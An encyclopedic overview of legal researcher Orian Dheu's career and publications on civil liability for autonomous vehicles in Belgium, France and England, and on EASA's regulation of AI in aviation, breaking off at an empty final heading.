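# Orian Dheu: career and work on liability for AI and autonomous vehicles

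## Education, posts and the legal question behind the research

Orian Dheu is a French-trained lawyer who studies civil liability for harm caused by artificial intelligence, especially by autonomous vehicles, which drive themselves for some or all of a journey. He wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject at the Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP), part of the Faculty of Law and Criminology at KU Leuven in Belgium. He has also published with colleagues there and elsewhere on aviation, people's trust in machines and the European Union's liability rules for AI. In *Living the life of a legal researcher* (2020), an ETN-SAS blog post from the second year of his doctorate, Dheu divided his research question into two parts: who is legally responsible when such a system causes damage, and who pays the victim.

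The EU has answered only part of that. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive (AILD), which would have made it easier to prove that someone's wrongful conduct had caused harm involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU did replace its 1985 Product Liability Directive (PLD), which makes producers liable for defective products, with Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the "revised PLD". In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) wants the EU to go further and hold a single operator liable for high-risk AI, even if that operator did nothing wrong. The debate has also reached the United States, where MIT's *AI4 Society Seminar* (2026) announced a talk by the legal scholar Florence G'sell. She took the AILD's withdrawal and American lawsuits over chatbots as reasons to ask what a workable liability regime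 would look like.

Dheu's publications date from 2019 to 2024, when the EU was still drafting legislation on the subject. They remain useful because they start from the general rules that apply when no special rule exists.

### From air law to Leuven

Dheu earned a bachelor's degree at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and then a master's in air law and management at Aix-Marseille University. According to ETN-SAS's *Orian Dheu, ESR15 (KU Leuven)*, he then spent almost three years at the French civil aviation administration in Paris, working on regulatory and legal questions in general aviation, which is roughly civil flying outside the airlines. The same profile lists his interests as air law, transportation law and the law of information and communication technology. He later worked on cars, but returned to aviation in 2021 with an article on AI in the field, written with Ivo Emanuilov.

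He joined CiTiP on 1 February 2019, according to *Orian Dheu*, his entry in researchportal.be, a Flemish database of researchers. In 2020, Dheu described the centre as employing around 50 people, most of them researchers. According to AI4Europe's *KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP law*, the centre has over 80 researchers, who work on the legal and ethical aspects of information technology and on intellectual property.

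Peggy Valcke was Dheu's "promoter", the Belgian term for the main supervisor of a doctorate, and Ilse Samoy was co-promoter. Under their supervision he wrote a research proposal and defended it before a jury, which approved the topic. His thesis, *Autonomous vehicles crashing the law* (2023), deals with extra-contractual liability and insurance in Belgian, French, English and EU law. Researchportal.be lists 28 September 2023 as the end of the doctoral project, but this is an administrative date and may not be the day he defended the thesis.

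Dheu continued to collaborate with Leuven after the project ended. The following year, he published a book chapter with both of his supervisors (Dheu, De Bruyne and colleagues, *Autonomous Vehicles and Civil Liability in Belgium*, 2024), and the Flemish database lists his CiTiP membership as ongoing. A copy of his Bluesky profile describes him as a jurist in a public administration and an affiliated research fellow at CiTiP. The date of that description is uncertain, and the employer's name is missing.

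Jan De Bruyne, the second author of the Belgian chapter, is the colleague with whom Dheu has published most. He co-wrote four of the eight publications in Dheu's database entry, including a 2023 article on the Commission's two liability proposals. Because so much of the work is joint, it is often impossible to separate Dheu's view from De Bruyne's. According to *Jan De Bruyne*, a biography from Singapore Management University, De Bruyne completed a doctorate in 2018 on the liability of third-party certifiers, the bodies that vouch for other firms' products, and then held a postdoctoral post at Ghent on robots and tort law. He joined CiTiP in October 2019, eight months after Dheu, and has led the centre since 1 January 2024, according to researchportal.be's *Jan De Bruyne*.

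### A lawyer in an engineering network

The doctoral post came with a place in Safer Autonomous Systems (SAS), a training network the EU funded under grant 812.788 of Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time. SAS began on 1 November 2018. Fraunhofer's *Safer Autonomous Systems* gives October 2022 as the end date, though the last reporting period ran to April 2023. The network trained 15 doctoral researchers, whom the EU calls "early-stage researchers" (ESRs), and Dheu was ESR15.

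The network grew out of a problem in safety engineering. According to *Updating safety and dependability engineering in the context of increasingly autonomous systems*, on the EU's research database CORDIS, most existing safety standards rest on the assumption that a human can take over when needed and that a system stops learning once it is in use. A driverless car has no human to take over, and software that keeps learning may behave differently a year later from how it behaved in testing.

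Nearly everyone else in SAS took an engineering approach to this problem. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's closing account, describes one researcher who developed monitors that check machine-learning systems while they run, another who made wireless links more resistant to electromagnetic interference, and another who tested a sensor algorithm for autonomous sailing on a real ship. It covers Dheu's work in half a sentence, which mentions an analysis of liability mechanisms and a new framework to improve legal certainty and safety. The results listed in CORDIS's *Safer Autonomous Systems* include three articles by Dheu and co-authors among dozens of technical papers. They also include a report on the gaps and inconsistencies that appear when existing liability regimes are applied to autonomous systems.

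Dheu's mentor inside the network was an engineer, Davy Pissoort, whose papers in that list deal largely with electromagnetic interference. In the blog post, Dheu said he wanted to work with engineers because a lawyer who does not know how a system works, or where it fails, will miss facts that change the legal answer. The network's industrial members included Bosch, Airbus and Jaguar Land Rover, the kind of firms that could be defendants in the cases he was studying. He expected to learn what worried them from the planned secondments.

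The original plan was wider than the thesis. It covered autonomous transport by road, sea and air, with "smart vehicles" as the case study, and aimed at a framework for allocating liability that would also serve as a "risk regulation tool". The phrase reflects the idea that liability can prevent accidents as well as compensate for them, because a firm has more reason to prevent accidents if it expects to pay for them. Buiten (2022) takes an economic approach to the same problem, examining how liability rules alter the incentives of producers, users and bystanders.

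### The ordinary rules, and a cyclist

Suppose a car hits a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's wrist and wrecking the bicycle. The cyclist has no contract with anyone in the car, so the claim falls under extra-contractual, or tort, liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm when no contract between the parties governs it.

Under fault-based liability, a cyclist suing a driver must prove a wrongful act, damage, and a causal link between them. This is not hard if the driver ran a red light in front of witnesses while looking at a phone. But the cyclist bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the court remains unconvinced. Without a witness, the cyclist may get nothing even if the driver did run the light. Legislators can ease this burden with a rebuttable presumption, a fact the court takes as proved unless the other side disproves it. The presumption doesn't change the driver's legal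 duties, only who loses when nobody can establish what happened.

Maastricht University's *On-Site PhD conferral Alexandru Daniël On* gives the usual definition of strict liability, under which the law can hold a person liable for damage even if that person was not at fault. If the owner of the car were strictly liable, the cyclist would need to show that the car caused the injury, but would not need to prove anything about the phone or the traffic light.

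Product liability applies when the car is defective. If the driver brakes in time but the brakes fail, the driver has done nothing wrong, and the cyclist can claim against the manufacturer under the PLD, however careful the manufacturer was. The cyclist must still prove that the brakes were defective, meaning roughly that they were less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the collision. According to Lexgo's *Autonomous vehicles in Belgium*, an overview of the Belgian rules, product liability covers personal injury and, on certain conditions, property damage, but not losses such as a missed opportunity.

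In practice, a Belgian cyclist would probably start with the car's insurer instead. Motor insurance is compulsory, and Article 29bis of the Belgian insurance law of 1989 lets pedestrians, cyclists and other "weak users" claim from the insurer of any vehicle involved in the accident without showing that the driver was at fault. The insurance covers only injury, death and, "quite oddly" according to Lexgo, clothing. The insurer would therefore pay for the wrist and the coat, but to claim for the bicycle the cyclist would have to use the other routes, which require proof.

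The two halves of Dheu's question, who pays and who is responsible, need separate answers here. The insurer pays, but it may then want to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### What changes when the car drives itself

If an autonomous car hit the same cyclist, the rules just described would still apply, because Belgium has no special liability regime for such vehicles and victims have to rely on the existing rules. Dheu and colleagues begin their chapter with this point. In *Civil liability challenges for the mobility field*, a poster that presented the SAS project in 2019, Dheu had already identified three features that strain those rules and posed a question about each. The questions were a research agenda, written in the first year of the doctorate, and Dheu did not answer them in the poster.

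One feature is autonomy. Dheu asked whether the manufacturer becomes more exposed to liability as the human operator's role fades. The example clearly points that way, since there is no longer a driver with a phone to blame. Vos (2024), in *Vehicles without a driver*, reports the Groningen lawyer Nynke Vellinga's view that traffic law takes the driver as its starting point and becomes obsolete once the car drives itself. De Bruyne and Werbrouck, in *Merging self-driving cars with the Law*, expect product liability to become more important as drivers' faults cause fewer accidents. Buiten writes that autonomous systems move control from users to producers.

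That reasoning is strongest for a car that never needs a human. It is weaker in the middle of the scale on Dheu's poster, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). A car that drives itself on the motorway and hands back control at the exit still needs a human to take over. The poster lists "Control transfer?" among its worries, which is reasonable because, if a collision happens during the handover, the driver and the manufacturer can dispute whether the car or the driver was in control.

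Dheu next asked whether new actors and new risks in mobility, which he described as a complex "eco-system", would widen the circle of those who might be liable. Dao's *Attributing Liability for Autonomous Vehicles* shows how large that circle can get, with driving spread over software, sensors, updates, connectivity, infrastructure and sometimes remote supervision. For the cyclist, the potential defendants could include the carmaker, the company that supplied the camera, the developer of the software that interprets its images, the network operator, and the owner who put off an update. Having more of them can easily make things worse for a victim, because each can blame the next and the cyclist has to pay a lawyer to sort them out.

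One answer to this is Bertolini's single responsible operator, a party the law names in advance as the one who pays for any accident. Dao is less convinced that the EU needs a new instrument for vehicles, and argues that it can manage without a single liability code by relying on insurance to compensate victims first, backed by modernised product liability. The two positions are closer than they look, because Bertolini writes about high-risk AI in general, much of which carries no compulsory insurance, whereas cars do carry it. If a car injures a cyclist, its insurer already does much of what a single operator would do.

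The remaining question on Dheu's poster, about evidence, is whether digitalisation and connectivity would make damage harder to attribute by making technologies depend on one another. For example, the camera might register the cyclist, the software might misclassify the shape as a shadow, and a correction sent over the network might arrive late. Each supplier may be able to show that its own part worked as specified, so the cyclist could know every company involved and still struggle to trace the harm to any one of them. The think tank CEPS has put the same obstacles on the agenda of its task force on AI liability: victims struggle to prove causation and to get technical evidence from providers, whose systems often work as "black boxes". Software that adapts after sale makes tracing the harm even harder, since the version that investigators examine may no longer be the one that was controlling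 the car.

This matters for every route that requires proof. In a fault-based claim the cyclist cannot identify the wrongful act, and in a product claim under the 1985 rules the cyclist cannot show the defect. The revised PLD partly addresses the problem. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* lists technical complexity and a defendant's failure to obey an order to disclose evidence among the things that can now trigger a presumption that the product was defective. Compulsory insurance avoids the problem for the broken wrist, because the insurer must pay for it whatever the car's data show. But an insurer seeking to recover that money from the carmaker still has to work out what went wrong inside the car, as does a cyclist seeking compensation for the bicycle.

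## Who pays when an autonomous vehicle crashes

Three of Dheu's works bear directly on this question: an article on what a vehicle is, his doctoral thesis, and the chapter on Belgium. The first was the eight-page article *The Emperor's new clothes: a roadmap for conceptualizing the New Vehicle* (2020). Its entry on researchportal.be has no abstract, but Dheu returned to the idea of rethinking the vehicle in his thesis three years later. He wrote the article with Charlotte Ducuing, who also worked with him and De Bruyne on the 2023 article about the Commission's liability proposals.

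### From cars to "mobility systems"

In *Autonomous vehicles crashing the law*, Dheu asks whether existing Belgian, French, English and EU rules suit autonomous vehicles. He treats autonomous cars as "mobility systems", in which functions that the law keeps apart may be "reshuffled and blurred". A conventional car has a maker, an owner and a driver, and the law attaches a form of liability to each. A robotaxi company, by contrast, might write the driving software, own the cars, update them overnight and sell the rides. When one of its cars hits a cyclist, the company is the producer, the owner and the nearest thing to a driver, so the cyclist has one obvious company to sue.

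Liability is harder to assign when a self-driving car is privately owned. The owner insures the car and chooses the destination, but the manufacturer decides how it brakes and can change that with an update years after the sale. Rules that hold the owner or driver liable therefore apply to someone who controls very little of what the car does on the road.

Dheu's abstract announces conclusions on whether the existing frameworks are suitable, followed by recommendations for changing them. It does not state what they are.

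The chapter Dheu and colleagues published the following year covers only Belgium's existing rules. It appeared in *Autonomous Vehicles and Civil Liability in a Global Perspective*, a collection of national reports that also covers Germany, Japan, Singapore and Colombia. De Bruyne and Jochen Tanghe had discussed some of the same issues in *Liability for Damage Caused by Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), which deals with users and producers under Belgian tort law. They thought most of their findings would apply in other legal systems too. That is plausible for the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a car, but less so for who pays first, because neighbouring countries differ a good deal on that.

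### Belgium's four routes

Book 6 of Belgium's new Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2025, a year after the chapter came out. It replaced the articles on which Belgian courts had built most of their liability law since 1804. Its drafters did not have self-driving cars in mind, and their preparatory papers mention AI only once, in a remark about the revision of the PLD. Belgium still has no special liability regime for these cars, but several of Book 6's general changes affect the four routes open to a victim.

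One route is to sue the person behind the wheel for fault. As Lexgo observed in 2020, it is hard to say whether someone who lets the car drive itself has done anything wrong. Book 6 defines a fault as the breach of a specific legal rule or of the general duty of care, and lists factors for judging care, such as how foreseeable the damage was and what it would have cost to prevent. On that test, merely using the car would not normally be careless, but sending it out in a snowstorm that its sensors cannot handle might be. Failing to take over in time, perhaps after trusting the car too much, might also be careless.

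Breaking the Highway Code is a fault in itself, so if a car runs a red light, the person supervising it could be at fault. That person may plead force majeure, the defence that it was impossible to comply with the rule. Book 6 makes this defence easier to use because the event no longer has to be both unforeseeable and unavoidable. The supervisor could argue that the violation was as unexpected as a sudden heart attack. If the courts accept this argument, which is not certain, the cyclist's fault claim fails.

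The cyclist can also sue the custodian of a defective thing, who is strictly liable. The custodian is the person with independent power to direct and control the thing, and a court presumes that this is the owner unless the owner proves otherwise. Before 2025 a defect meant an abnormal characteristic, so the court had to compare the thing with a normal example of its kind. That comparison works for a cracked brake disc but is awkward for software, because if every car of a model misreads cyclists in low sun, arguably none of them is abnormal. Under Book 6, a thing is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect, which is also the test in product liability law.

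Proof remains a problem on this route, and custody is also uncertain. The Belgian law firm ALTIUS asks in *Autonomous vehicles and insurance* who is the custodian of licensed software that runs in the cloud. A car owner hardly directs or controls such software. A court could avoid this question by treating the whole car as the defective thing and the owner as its custodian, but the owner would then pay for a mistake that only the manufacturer could have corrected.

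Product liability claims are made against the manufacturer rather than the owner. ALTIUS pointed out that software might not qualify as a product under the existing rules. It also asked how to judge a system that learns, given that the defect must exist when the product goes on the market. The revised Product Liability Directive, which Belgium has to transpose by December 2026, deals with both points.

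The remaining route, a claim against the car's insurer under Article 29bis, avoids these arguments. It lies outside the Civil Code and applies whether a human or a computer was driving.

Book 6 also helps a cyclist who cannot tell which of several companies caused the crash. Suppose a camera supplier and a software developer each made a mistake for which the law holds them liable, but nobody can establish which mistake caused the crash. Under Article 6.23, each pays in proportion to the likelihood that its mistake was the cause. If the court puts the odds at 60 to 40, the supplier pays 60% of the damage and the developer 40%. A company that proves its mistake was not the cause pays nothing. Where only one company was at fault but the crash might have happened anyway, Article 6.22 gives partial compensation on the same principle. Both articles deal only with causation, so the cyclist must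 still show that each company did something that makes it liable, which may be harder than proving causation when software is involved.

### One crash in three countries

Suppose a privately owned car is driving itself through a town when its software misreads a cyclist. The car hits the cyclist and then a lamp post. The cyclist has a broken wrist and a wrecked bicycle, and the owner, who was in the driver's seat, has a broken arm. The car is insured, and neither the owner nor the cyclist did anything wrong. This example uses the three countries in Dheu's thesis but is not one of its findings.

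| | Who pays the cyclist first | Who pays the owner first | Who may have to pay in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | The car's insurer, for the wrist and clothing but not the bicycle | Nobody automatically, if the owner counts as the driver | The carmaker or another company, if someone proves a defect or fault |
| France | The car's insurer, for the wrist and the bicycle | Nobody automatically | The carmaker or another company, on similar proof |
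| England | The car's insurer, for the wrist and the bicycle | The car's insurer | Anyone else liable to the victims, on similar proof |

In Belgium the owner is much worse off than the cyclist. Article 29bis excludes drivers, and compulsory motor insurance covers harm to other people, so the owner gets nothing from the policy unless it includes optional cover for the driver. A custody claim would not help, because the owner is the presumed custodian. The owner is left with a product liability claim against the carmaker and has to prove a defect.

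All this assumes that the owner was "driving". Article 29bis protects passengers, and an owner who was reading while the car drove itself could reasonably claim to be one. That claim is weak if the car can require human help at any moment, but it would be hard to reject if the car had no steering wheel.

France's traffic accident law, *Loi n° 85-677 du 5 juillet 1985*, applies whenever a motor vehicle is involved in an accident. The driver or custodian cannot plead force majeure or the act of a third party against a victim, so the insurer cannot refuse to pay an injured cyclist because a software supplier made the mistake. It also cannot reduce the payment for the injury because the cyclist was careless, unless the carelessness was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. This exception does not apply to victims who are under 16, over 70 or severely disabled. For damage to the bicycle,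 the cyclist's ordinary carelessness can reduce the payment or rule it out. The insurer must make an injured victim an offer within eight months of the accident, and owes interest at twice the legal rate if the offer is late.

A French driver can claim under the same law, though any fault of their own counts against the claim. But the claim must be against a driver or custodian, and in this example the only vehicle involved belongs to the injured person. The driver therefore has nobody else to claim from unless a court decides that custody of the car had passed to the manufacturer. If an employer owned the car and had kept custody of it, the person in the driver's seat could probably claim against the employer, and the employer's insurer would pay.

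France changed its rules on criminal liability for automated driving in 2021. According to the French Ministry of Ecology's *Ordinance n° 2021-443* (2021), a summary of the changes, the manufacturer or its agent is criminally liable while the automated system is active. The human, whom the ministry still calls the driver, decides when to switch the system on. If the system can no longer cope, it must prompt the driver to take over and, if the driver does not, bring the vehicle to safety. These rules do not govern compensation, so the owner could avoid punishment for what the car did and still have no automatic claim for their own injuries.

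Britain wrote a new rule on compensation itself, which applies in England, in Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The official text appears under the heading *Automated vehicles* (2022). If a car on a government list causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is directly liable to "an insured person or any other person" who suffers damage, which includes the owner. The insurer pays for the arm, the wrist and the bicycle, but not for the car.

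The owner can lose this protection. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate. The policy may also exclude a claim by an owner who failed to install an update they should have known was safety-critical, if that failure directly caused the accident. The insurer must still pay the cyclist in that case, but can recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

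A careless cyclist can receive less compensation in England than in France. If the cyclist was riding without lights, an English court can reduce the award to reflect the cyclist's share of responsibility. Courts normally do this by comparing the victim's fault with the defendant's, which is difficult when the defendant is an insurer that was not involved in the crash. The 2018 Act solves this by treating the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. In France, the same cyclist would usually receive full compensation for the wrist injury but might receive less for the bicycle.

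After settling the claim, the English insurer can pursue anyone else who is liable to the victim. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* points out that the 2018 Act did not change when a driver or manufacturer is liable. The insurer therefore still has to make a case against the carmaker under the ordinary liability rules.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals mainly with matters other than who pays. It introduces the "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not doing so. With some exceptions, that person is not criminally liable for how the car drives. This provision was not in force when the Act passed. Every authorised vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, a body responsible for how it drives. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a public register will identify this entity.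 Insurers will at least be able to use the register to find out whom to contact first.

### Whether motor insurance is enough

How much a country needs a special regime depends on the law it already has. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, explains that compensation in England and Wales rests on negligence combined with compulsory insurance. English courts hold drivers to a standard that can come close to strict liability, but liability still requires a driver who fell short of it. A machine cannot be negligent because it is not a person. Without the 2018 Act, the cyclist might have had no negligent driver to sue, and the insurer might have had no liability to cover. Belgium and France did not have this gap for injured cyclists, because insurers there had to pay them whether or not a driver was at fault.

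That is the best argument for relying on motor insurance where it already works this way. The rule spares the cyclist any dispute over the software, and it covers both old and new cars, which will share the roads for decades. It also covers a collision during a handover without anyone having to establish who was in control at that second. Motor insurers already handle many road accidents. A new regime would have to do better for the cyclist, and it is hard to see how it would, except by extending the Belgian cover to the bicycle.

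The case for a special regime is much stronger for the person in the driver's seat. Motor insurance was built on the idea that the driver is the source of the danger and other people need protection. Once the car drives itself, the person in the seat is exposed to the manufacturer's mistakes much as a passenger is. Britain recognised this when it let insured people claim. Belgium and France could do the same with a fairly short amendment, either by extending the insurer's duty to the user of a self-driving car or by stating that such a user is not a driver. French lawmakers would also have to specify who owes the compensation when the user owns the car.

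Lexgo expected Belgium to need a broader, dedicated regime that might base liability on the mere use of an autonomous vehicle. The cyclist could then claim for the bicycle without proving a defect, but the user would have to pay for damage caused by a machine they do not control. *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*, by Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, contrasts two existing models. German law focuses on the driver and the keeper, roughly the person who runs the car for their own purposes, while the English Act focuses on the insurer. The difference may be small for a cyclist, since the keeper's insurer pays in the end, but it matters more to an injured keeper, who can hardly claim against himself.

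People will litigate over when a special regime applies. The British rule covers a car only while it is "driving itself", meaning that nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A car that needs constant supervision is therefore outside the rule, however much of the steering it does. If the insurer disputes that the car was driving itself at the moment of impact, the cyclist may have to prove that a human was negligent. The Act reduces this problem a little by including accidents that a self-driving car only partly caused. Under Belgian and French law, the cyclist's claim does not depend on whether the car was driving itself.

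Neither approach settles how much the manufacturer ends up paying. If insurers seldom recover what they paid from manufacturers, car owners will pay for software errors through their premiums, and liability will be of little use as the "risk regulation tool" Dheu had in mind. Insurers do have an advantage over individual victims. An insurer with thousands of policies on the same model may see the same mistake fifty times, and that pattern could help prove a defect even if no single crash would.

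## AI in aviation and excessive trust in machines

Pilots have supervised machines for much longer than car owners have. Lawrence Sperry invented an autopilot as early as 1912, and many airliners can now land themselves. Emanuilov and Dheu (2021), in *Flying High for AI?*, ask whether aviation regulators are also ready for AI. The article, to which the two lawyers contributed equally, critiques the first AI roadmap from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in early 2020. EASA certifies aircraft and prepares the EU's aviation safety rules. Emanuilov and Dheu thought the roadmap was a good start, but they objected to how it handled its central idea, "trustworthy" AI, and to its failure to address liability.

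### EASA's four building blocks

Regulators normally approve aircraft software by checking that engineers wrote down what it should do, turned each requirement into code and tested the result. Machine learning does not fit this method well. A program that learns to spot other aircraft in camera images picks up what a glider looks like from examples, so no line of its code describes one.

EASA proposed four "building blocks" to deal with this. In one of them, trustworthiness analysis, a developer compares the planned system with the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which include human oversight, safety, privacy and accountability. Emanuilov and Dheu call this a preliminary "go/no go" test.

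Learning assurance moves much of the checking from the code to the data. The developer of the aircraft-spotting system would have to show that its training images were accurate and complete enough, covering both gliders and airliners in haze and clear sky. EASA admitted that it would be hard to describe everything such a system is meant to do.

Explainability means that people can understand why the system gave a warning or failed to give one. Emanuilov and Dheu found this part of the roadmap thin because it mostly listed existing research, but they agreed with EASA that the first difficulty is defining what counts as an explanation.

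Safety risk mitigation addresses the risk that remains when engineers cannot fully explain how an AI system reaches its outputs. They might keep a pilot involved in the decision, add a conventional safety net or have a second AI system monitor the first.

### Loose definitions and "ethical AI"

EASA's 2020 roadmap defined AI as "any technology that appears to emulate the performance of a human". Emanuilov and Dheu object that ordinary automation can do that too, at least in simple, repetitive tasks. They also complain that EASA used "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably, and that a longer definition, with systems "coming to [their] own conclusions", made software sound like an independent agent. The definition matters in practice because manufacturers need to know which of their products the extra checks apply to. Emanuilov and Dheu's own test, whether a system pursues a goal that humans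 have set, does not separate AI from ordinary automation either, because an old-fashioned autopilot holding a set altitude also passes it.

Emanuilov and Dheu argue more convincingly that trustworthiness belongs to the institutions that manage risk and approve AI systems, not to the systems themselves. A passenger cannot inspect a neural network, but can ask whether the people who approved it were competent and independent. Many people asked this about the American regulator after the Boeing 737 Max accidents. Emanuilov and Dheu therefore want EASA to define trust case by case, according to the risks, the system's autonomy and the authority's ability to assess it. This makes sense for passengers, but pilots have to decide during the flight whether to believe a particular warning, and they cannot do that just by knowing that the system was certified.

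The paper treats "ethical AI" as too vague a term for certification, where an applicant needs to know what it must prove. It describes the phrase as shorthand for voluntary self-regulation and warns that mixing it with legal terms leaves people unsure which rules are binding. For example, an airline might use a model to predict which crews will be badly fatigued and assign those crews to short, unprofitable routes. This may be good for safety, but over the years it could change how crews compare with one another and lead the airline to treat them differently. A manufacturer's model might also improve engine safety for one customer but not for another, perhaps because the first has a more profitable data-sharing agreement. The two cases raise different questions of fairness, so an inspector told only to check that a system is "fair" would not know what to check.

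### Pilots who rely too much, and planes without pilots

Emanuilov and Dheu were surprised that the roadmap said so little about pilots' overreliance on automation, which they call the "automation paradox". They name it as a contributing factor in the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Because the autopilot had disconnected, the accident is not purely a case of excessive trust, but it also shows how badly prepared a crew can be after leaving most of the flying to a machine. Emanuilov and Dheu expect AI to make overreliance worse, which seems likely because a system that is almost always right gives pilots little practice in noticing when it is wrong.

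Emanuilov and Dheu consider the argument for removing pilots far-fetched. Its supporters can cite a review, mentioned in the article, which found that human factors contribute to about 75% of aircraft accidents. Emanuilov and Dheu reply that accidents usually have several interacting causes, and that people sometimes save an aircraft in a situation that a fully automated system might not have managed. On United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, damage from the tail engine disabled many of the flight controls, but the crew still managed a crash landing that about two-thirds of those on board survived.

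The example shows a weakness in the 75% figure, which counts accidents that people helped to cause but not those they prevented. However, one rescue cannot show that pilots make flying safer overall. That would require knowing how often pilots save aircraft that a computer would have lost, and the article does not include that figure.

### Sandboxes and new standards

The authors' main proposal is a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority relaxes certain rules so that companies can test new products under its supervision. Until then, regulators had used sandboxes mainly in financial technology and, more recently, data protection, though the UK's Civil Aviation Authority had just started one. An aviation sandbox would have three aims:

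- to let the regulator observe and steer new ways of certifying AI, and make sure they comply with the law;
- to encourage innovation through competition;
- to help everyone predict risks, write guidance and plan for the public's reaction.

The first aim is probably the most useful, because companies know far more about their systems than the regulator does. A sandbox would be worse at showing that a system is safe enough for routine flights, since serious failures in aviation are so rare that a few months without one prove very little.

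Emanuilov and Dheu also want regulators to use AI. Regulators tend to update safety assessments after an accident. If they analysed operating data continuously, they could see how an approved system performs over time and step in earlier. Emanuilov and Dheu accept that handing rulemaking functions to a machine creates new liability risks.

The aviation industry has spent over eighty years agreeing on standards for automation, and new AI systems will have to communicate safely with older equipment. Emanuilov and Dheu think the industry may have to "unroll" some existing standards and start again.

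### Liability in shared airspace

Airline passengers are already fairly well protected. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is strictly liable for a passenger's injury or death up to a threshold. Above it, the airline is presumed liable but can rebut the presumption. Emanuilov and Dheu put the threshold at 100,000 special drawing rights, an international unit of account. This was the convention's original figure, which the International Civil Aviation Organization has since raised for inflation. Like the Belgian cyclist claiming from the car's insurer, the passenger does not first have to prove whether a human or a computer made the mistake.

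The Rome Convention of 1952 makes aircraft operators strictly liable to people harmed on the ground, but few countries have ratified it. National laws differ on whether victims must prove fault and whether compensation is capped.

The hardest questions concern air traffic management. Because controlling airspace is normally a sovereign function, the state is usually liable for mistakes, and liability depends on where the wrongful act or omission took place. A controller in one country might rely on software that predicts flight paths, which a company runs on servers in a second country using radar data from a third. Two aircraft could collide if the data arrive late, the software misses a conflict and the controller does not notice.

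Each mistake contributed to the collision, and it is not obvious where the wrongful act happened. Emanuilov and Dheu argue that rules built for a single wrongdoer work badly for such a chain. Belgium's new rule on proportional liability would not obviously help, because it is for cases where nobody knows which mistake caused the damage, and here all of them did. Emanuilov and Dheu add that victims might also sue the body that set the standard or the regulator that certified the software, and they ask who would be liable if a system were allowed to depart from a rule within set limits.

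Manufacturers may face more claims too. Some engine makers now sell flying hours instead of engines. If such a company uses an airline's data to predict faults and adjust its engines, its responsibilities start to overlap with the airline's. Dheu and his co-authors had already described this blurring of product and service in their article on the "new vehicle".

Emanuilov and Dheu want clear rules that fit the risks of each use of AI, but they do not propose a liability regime of their own. They think even aviation may be too varied for a single regime.

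### What EASA has done since

EASA has since taken up several of the same issues, though there is no sign that the article prompted this. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) does not list the article among its references, and EASA attributes the update to new technology and the industry's changing views.

The new roadmap dropped the comparison with human performance. It took its definition from the draft AI Act, which referred to "human-defined objectives", much as Emanuilov and Dheu had wanted. But EASA called this definition even wider than the old one. By late 2025 the objectives could be "explicit or implicit", according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, an EASA representative.

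EASA did more about pilots by giving human factors their own building block. It split explainability between that block and a broader one called AI assurance, which also absorbed learning assurance, and it kept the blocks for trustworthiness analysis and risk mitigation. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

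The ethics assessment also remains, but Waller divides it into narrower objectives, including privacy, unfair bias and the risk that people lose their skills. An inspector could now examine the crew-fatigue model for unfair bias, but would still have to decide what counts as a fair allocation of routes.

In November 2025 EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the draft would initially limit how safety-critical an AI system can be. Certified systems could not keep learning in service. Developers would have to train updates offline and introduce them through controlled changes, while operators monitored the systems for declining performance. This monitoring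 resembles the continuous assessment that Emanuilov and Dheu wanted, and the ban on learning in service avoids, for now, the problem of certifying software that keeps changing.

The nearest equivalent to a sandbox in EASA's 2023 roadmap is the "innovation partnership contract". EASA advises a company on an early project and learns about the technology and possible gaps in the rules. This serves the first of the sandbox's aims, but the roadmap does not mention relaxing any rules for these companies. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the NPA also encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

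The agency is also considering AI for its own work, including assessing the data that companies submit for certification. It has been more conservative about standards than Emanuilov and Dheu. It is helping industry committees write new standards for AI, but it believes that the existing principles of software assurance still work at the level of the whole system and need extending mainly to cover data and learning.

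People still disagree about the pilot's future. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. EASA's latest concept paper, released for comment in June (EASA, 2026), already covers operations in which the human is remote or absent. In 2023 the agency relayed industry forecasts that single-pilot airliners might be approved around 2035, and fully autonomous AI only after 2050.

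None of these rules was final in September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, applying the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

Liability remains outside EASA's remit. Aviation professionals nevertheless named it as a risk in an EASA survey, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. In its 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but it does not answer the question.

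### Overtrust

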